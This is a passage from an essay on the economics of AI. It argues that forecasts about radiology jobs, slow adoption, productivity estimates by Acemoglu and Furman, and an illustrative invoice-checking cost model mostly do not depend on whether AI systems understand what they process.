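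Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 per cent since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400, while the clinic used AI widely to sharpen images and flag possible problems. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

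Part of the trouble was reliability. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that it often did worse on X-rays from hospitals it hadn't trained on. Networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, and pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than in others, so the hospital was a useful clue that had nothing to do with lungs. A sceptic about functional understanding could have predicted this failure.

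But the forecast would probably have failed even with perfect software, because it assumed that software able to read scans would replace radiologists. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. Suppose reading scans takes half their week and software halves that time. Each radiologist can then do the same work in three-quarters of a week, or a third more work in a full week. If quicker results lead doctors to order a third more scans, with the consultations and procedures that follow, hospitals need the same number of radiologists as before. A forecaster who looked only at employment would wrongly conclude that the software had no effect.

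### Slow adoption without a theory of understanding

Narayanan and Kapoor based their economic forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on these later steps. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that adoption is slow because organisations have to change their procedures, retrain staff and work out who is responsible for mistakes. Regulators require evidence before they allow a new system into medicine or other work where mistakes can kill people, and collecting that evidence takes time however good the system is.

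Electricity is the standard example of a technology whose economic effects came late. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, described factories laid out around one large engine that drove every machine through belts. Electric motors allowed a different kind of factory, but only if owners were willing to redesign the building and the work in it. The change sped up only after 1914–17, more than 30 years after the first public power stations opened. The reasons for this delay had nothing to do with understanding, so a similar delay with AI would not by itself show that AI systems don't understand.

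Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore forecast modest economic effects for the 2020s without assuming anything about whether AI systems understand. A reader can accept the forecast whether they believe Claude understands everything it reads or nothing. The forecast is also consistent with what Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group agreed on in November 2025, that benchmark scores would soon be very high.

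The best objection is that the speed of adoption depends partly on capability. An electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory around it. An AI system that could learn a company's procedures as a new employee does would require much less reorganisation, and founders could build new companies around it from the start. Functional understanding would then speed up adoption, because a system that copes with changed circumstances needs less supervision. Recent data partly support both sides. Todd reports that 5.7 per cent of work tasks were AI-assisted by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4. If AI cuts the time for each of those tasks by a quarter, it saves only about 1.4 per cent of all working time. Such a small saving would explain the pattern in the title of Bove's *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (2026).

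### Acemoglu's hard tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a modest forecast by a different route in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated the effect of AI on total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. The gain is roughly the share of work that AI changes multiplied by the average saving on that work. He took about 20 per cent of work to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of that within ten years, which makes 4.6 per cent. With average cost savings of about 14.4 per cent,

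0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or a gain of 0.66 per cent over the whole decade.

Acemoglu then lowered the estimate because the savings came from experiments on what he calls easy tasks, such as writing short pieces of text. In hard tasks the right action depends on many details of the situation, and there is no clear measure of success to learn from. His example is finding the cause of a persistent cough and choosing a treatment. He treated about 27 per cent of the affected work as hard and assumed that AI would save a quarter as much there:

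0.66 × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) ≈ 0.53 per cent.

The assumption about hard tasks comes closest to a claim about understanding. Coping with the details of a new situation is part of functional understanding, though the lack of a clear measure of success would also hold back a system that had it. This assumption removes only 0.13 percentage points from the forecast gain. The assumption about what firms can profitably automate matters far more. If they could automate all of the exposed work at the same average saving, the gain would be 2.9 per cent. A fall in the price of using AI would therefore change the forecast much more than settling Nora and Tom's disagreement about hard tasks.

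The estimate is also getting old, since its savings figures come from studies of an early version of ChatGPT and a tool built on GPT-3. It leaves out anything AI might contribute by speeding up scientific research. Someone who expects AI to automate much of that research has reason to reject the forecast, again without having to decide what the models understand.

### GDP and productivity in 2026

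The latest figures for the United States are small, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on them exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about three-quarters of it went on imports, which don't count towards American GDP. Furman estimated that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent, and that the boom and the rise in share prices had together raised it by about 0.6 per cent.

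These numbers measure spending on AI, not what AI does. A domestic builder's work on a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether the computers inside are used to prove theorems or not used at all. Furman left productivity gains out of the calculation and called the signs of them "debatable and not large".

Economists disagree about those signs. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford thinks the gains have begun, as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. He argues that productivity follows a J-curve, dipping or stalling while firms spend time and money reorganising, then climbing as they benefit. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms were using the workers and equipment they already had. The Federal Reserve staff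 paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds only small effects so far, and attributes the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. It also finds that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

The J-curve is a reasonable theory, but it makes weak productivity growth hard to interpret. The systems could be no good, or firms could still be reorganising around very good ones. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* does describe a specific prediction, Brynjolfsson's bet with the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8 per cent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. But whoever wins, we will learn very little about language models from the result, because nearly three of those ten years passed before the release of ChatGPT,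 and they included a pandemic.

### Counting errors in one occupation

Economic evidence is more useful when it comes from an earlier step, such as the cost of mistakes and of checking for them. Suppose an accounts office pays $30 an hour for staff who take six minutes to enter an invoice. An AI system enters one for 10 cents, and an employee checks it in two minutes. An uncaught mistake costs $300 on average, and an employee working alone makes one in every 500 invoices.

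| Method | Entry | Checking | Uncaught mistakes | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee alone | $3.00 | – | $0.60 | $3.60 |
| AI with checking, 1 uncaught mistake in 1,000 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $0.30 | $1.40 |
| AI with checking, 1 in 100 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $4.10 |

The two AI systems might look much the same in a demonstration, but one cuts the office's costs by more than half and the other raises them. The persistent-error claim is about this difference. Tom should expect checking to stay slow, because employees can't predict which invoices a system without functional understanding will get wrong. Nora should expect staff to check less each year without the cost of mistakes rising. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with Nora about the offices that use the system but still expect few offices to use it.

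A change in the rules would better distinguish Nora's view from Tom's. Suppose a new sales tax takes effect and everyone has its text. Suppose also that the probability of checking time doubling in the following month is 0.7 if the system lacks functional understanding of the work and 0.2 if it has it. If checking time does double, the odds against understanding rise by a factor of 3.5, and Nora's confidence should fall from 80 per cent to 53. The profit figure in the earlier example would hardly have changed her confidence.

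Checking time is also an imperfect measure, because an office may keep checking out of habit or because the law requires a signature, and staff may stop checking because they are bored. The office can correct for both problems by having a second accountant audit a random sample of invoices, including some that nobody else has checked, and by timing employees on the same invoices without AI. It would also need to record when the AI model changes, because a better model could hide the effect of the new tax. An office that handles 10,000 invoices a month could distinguish one mistake in 100 from one in 1,000 by auditing about 1,000 invoices, years before any effect on national productivity became clear.
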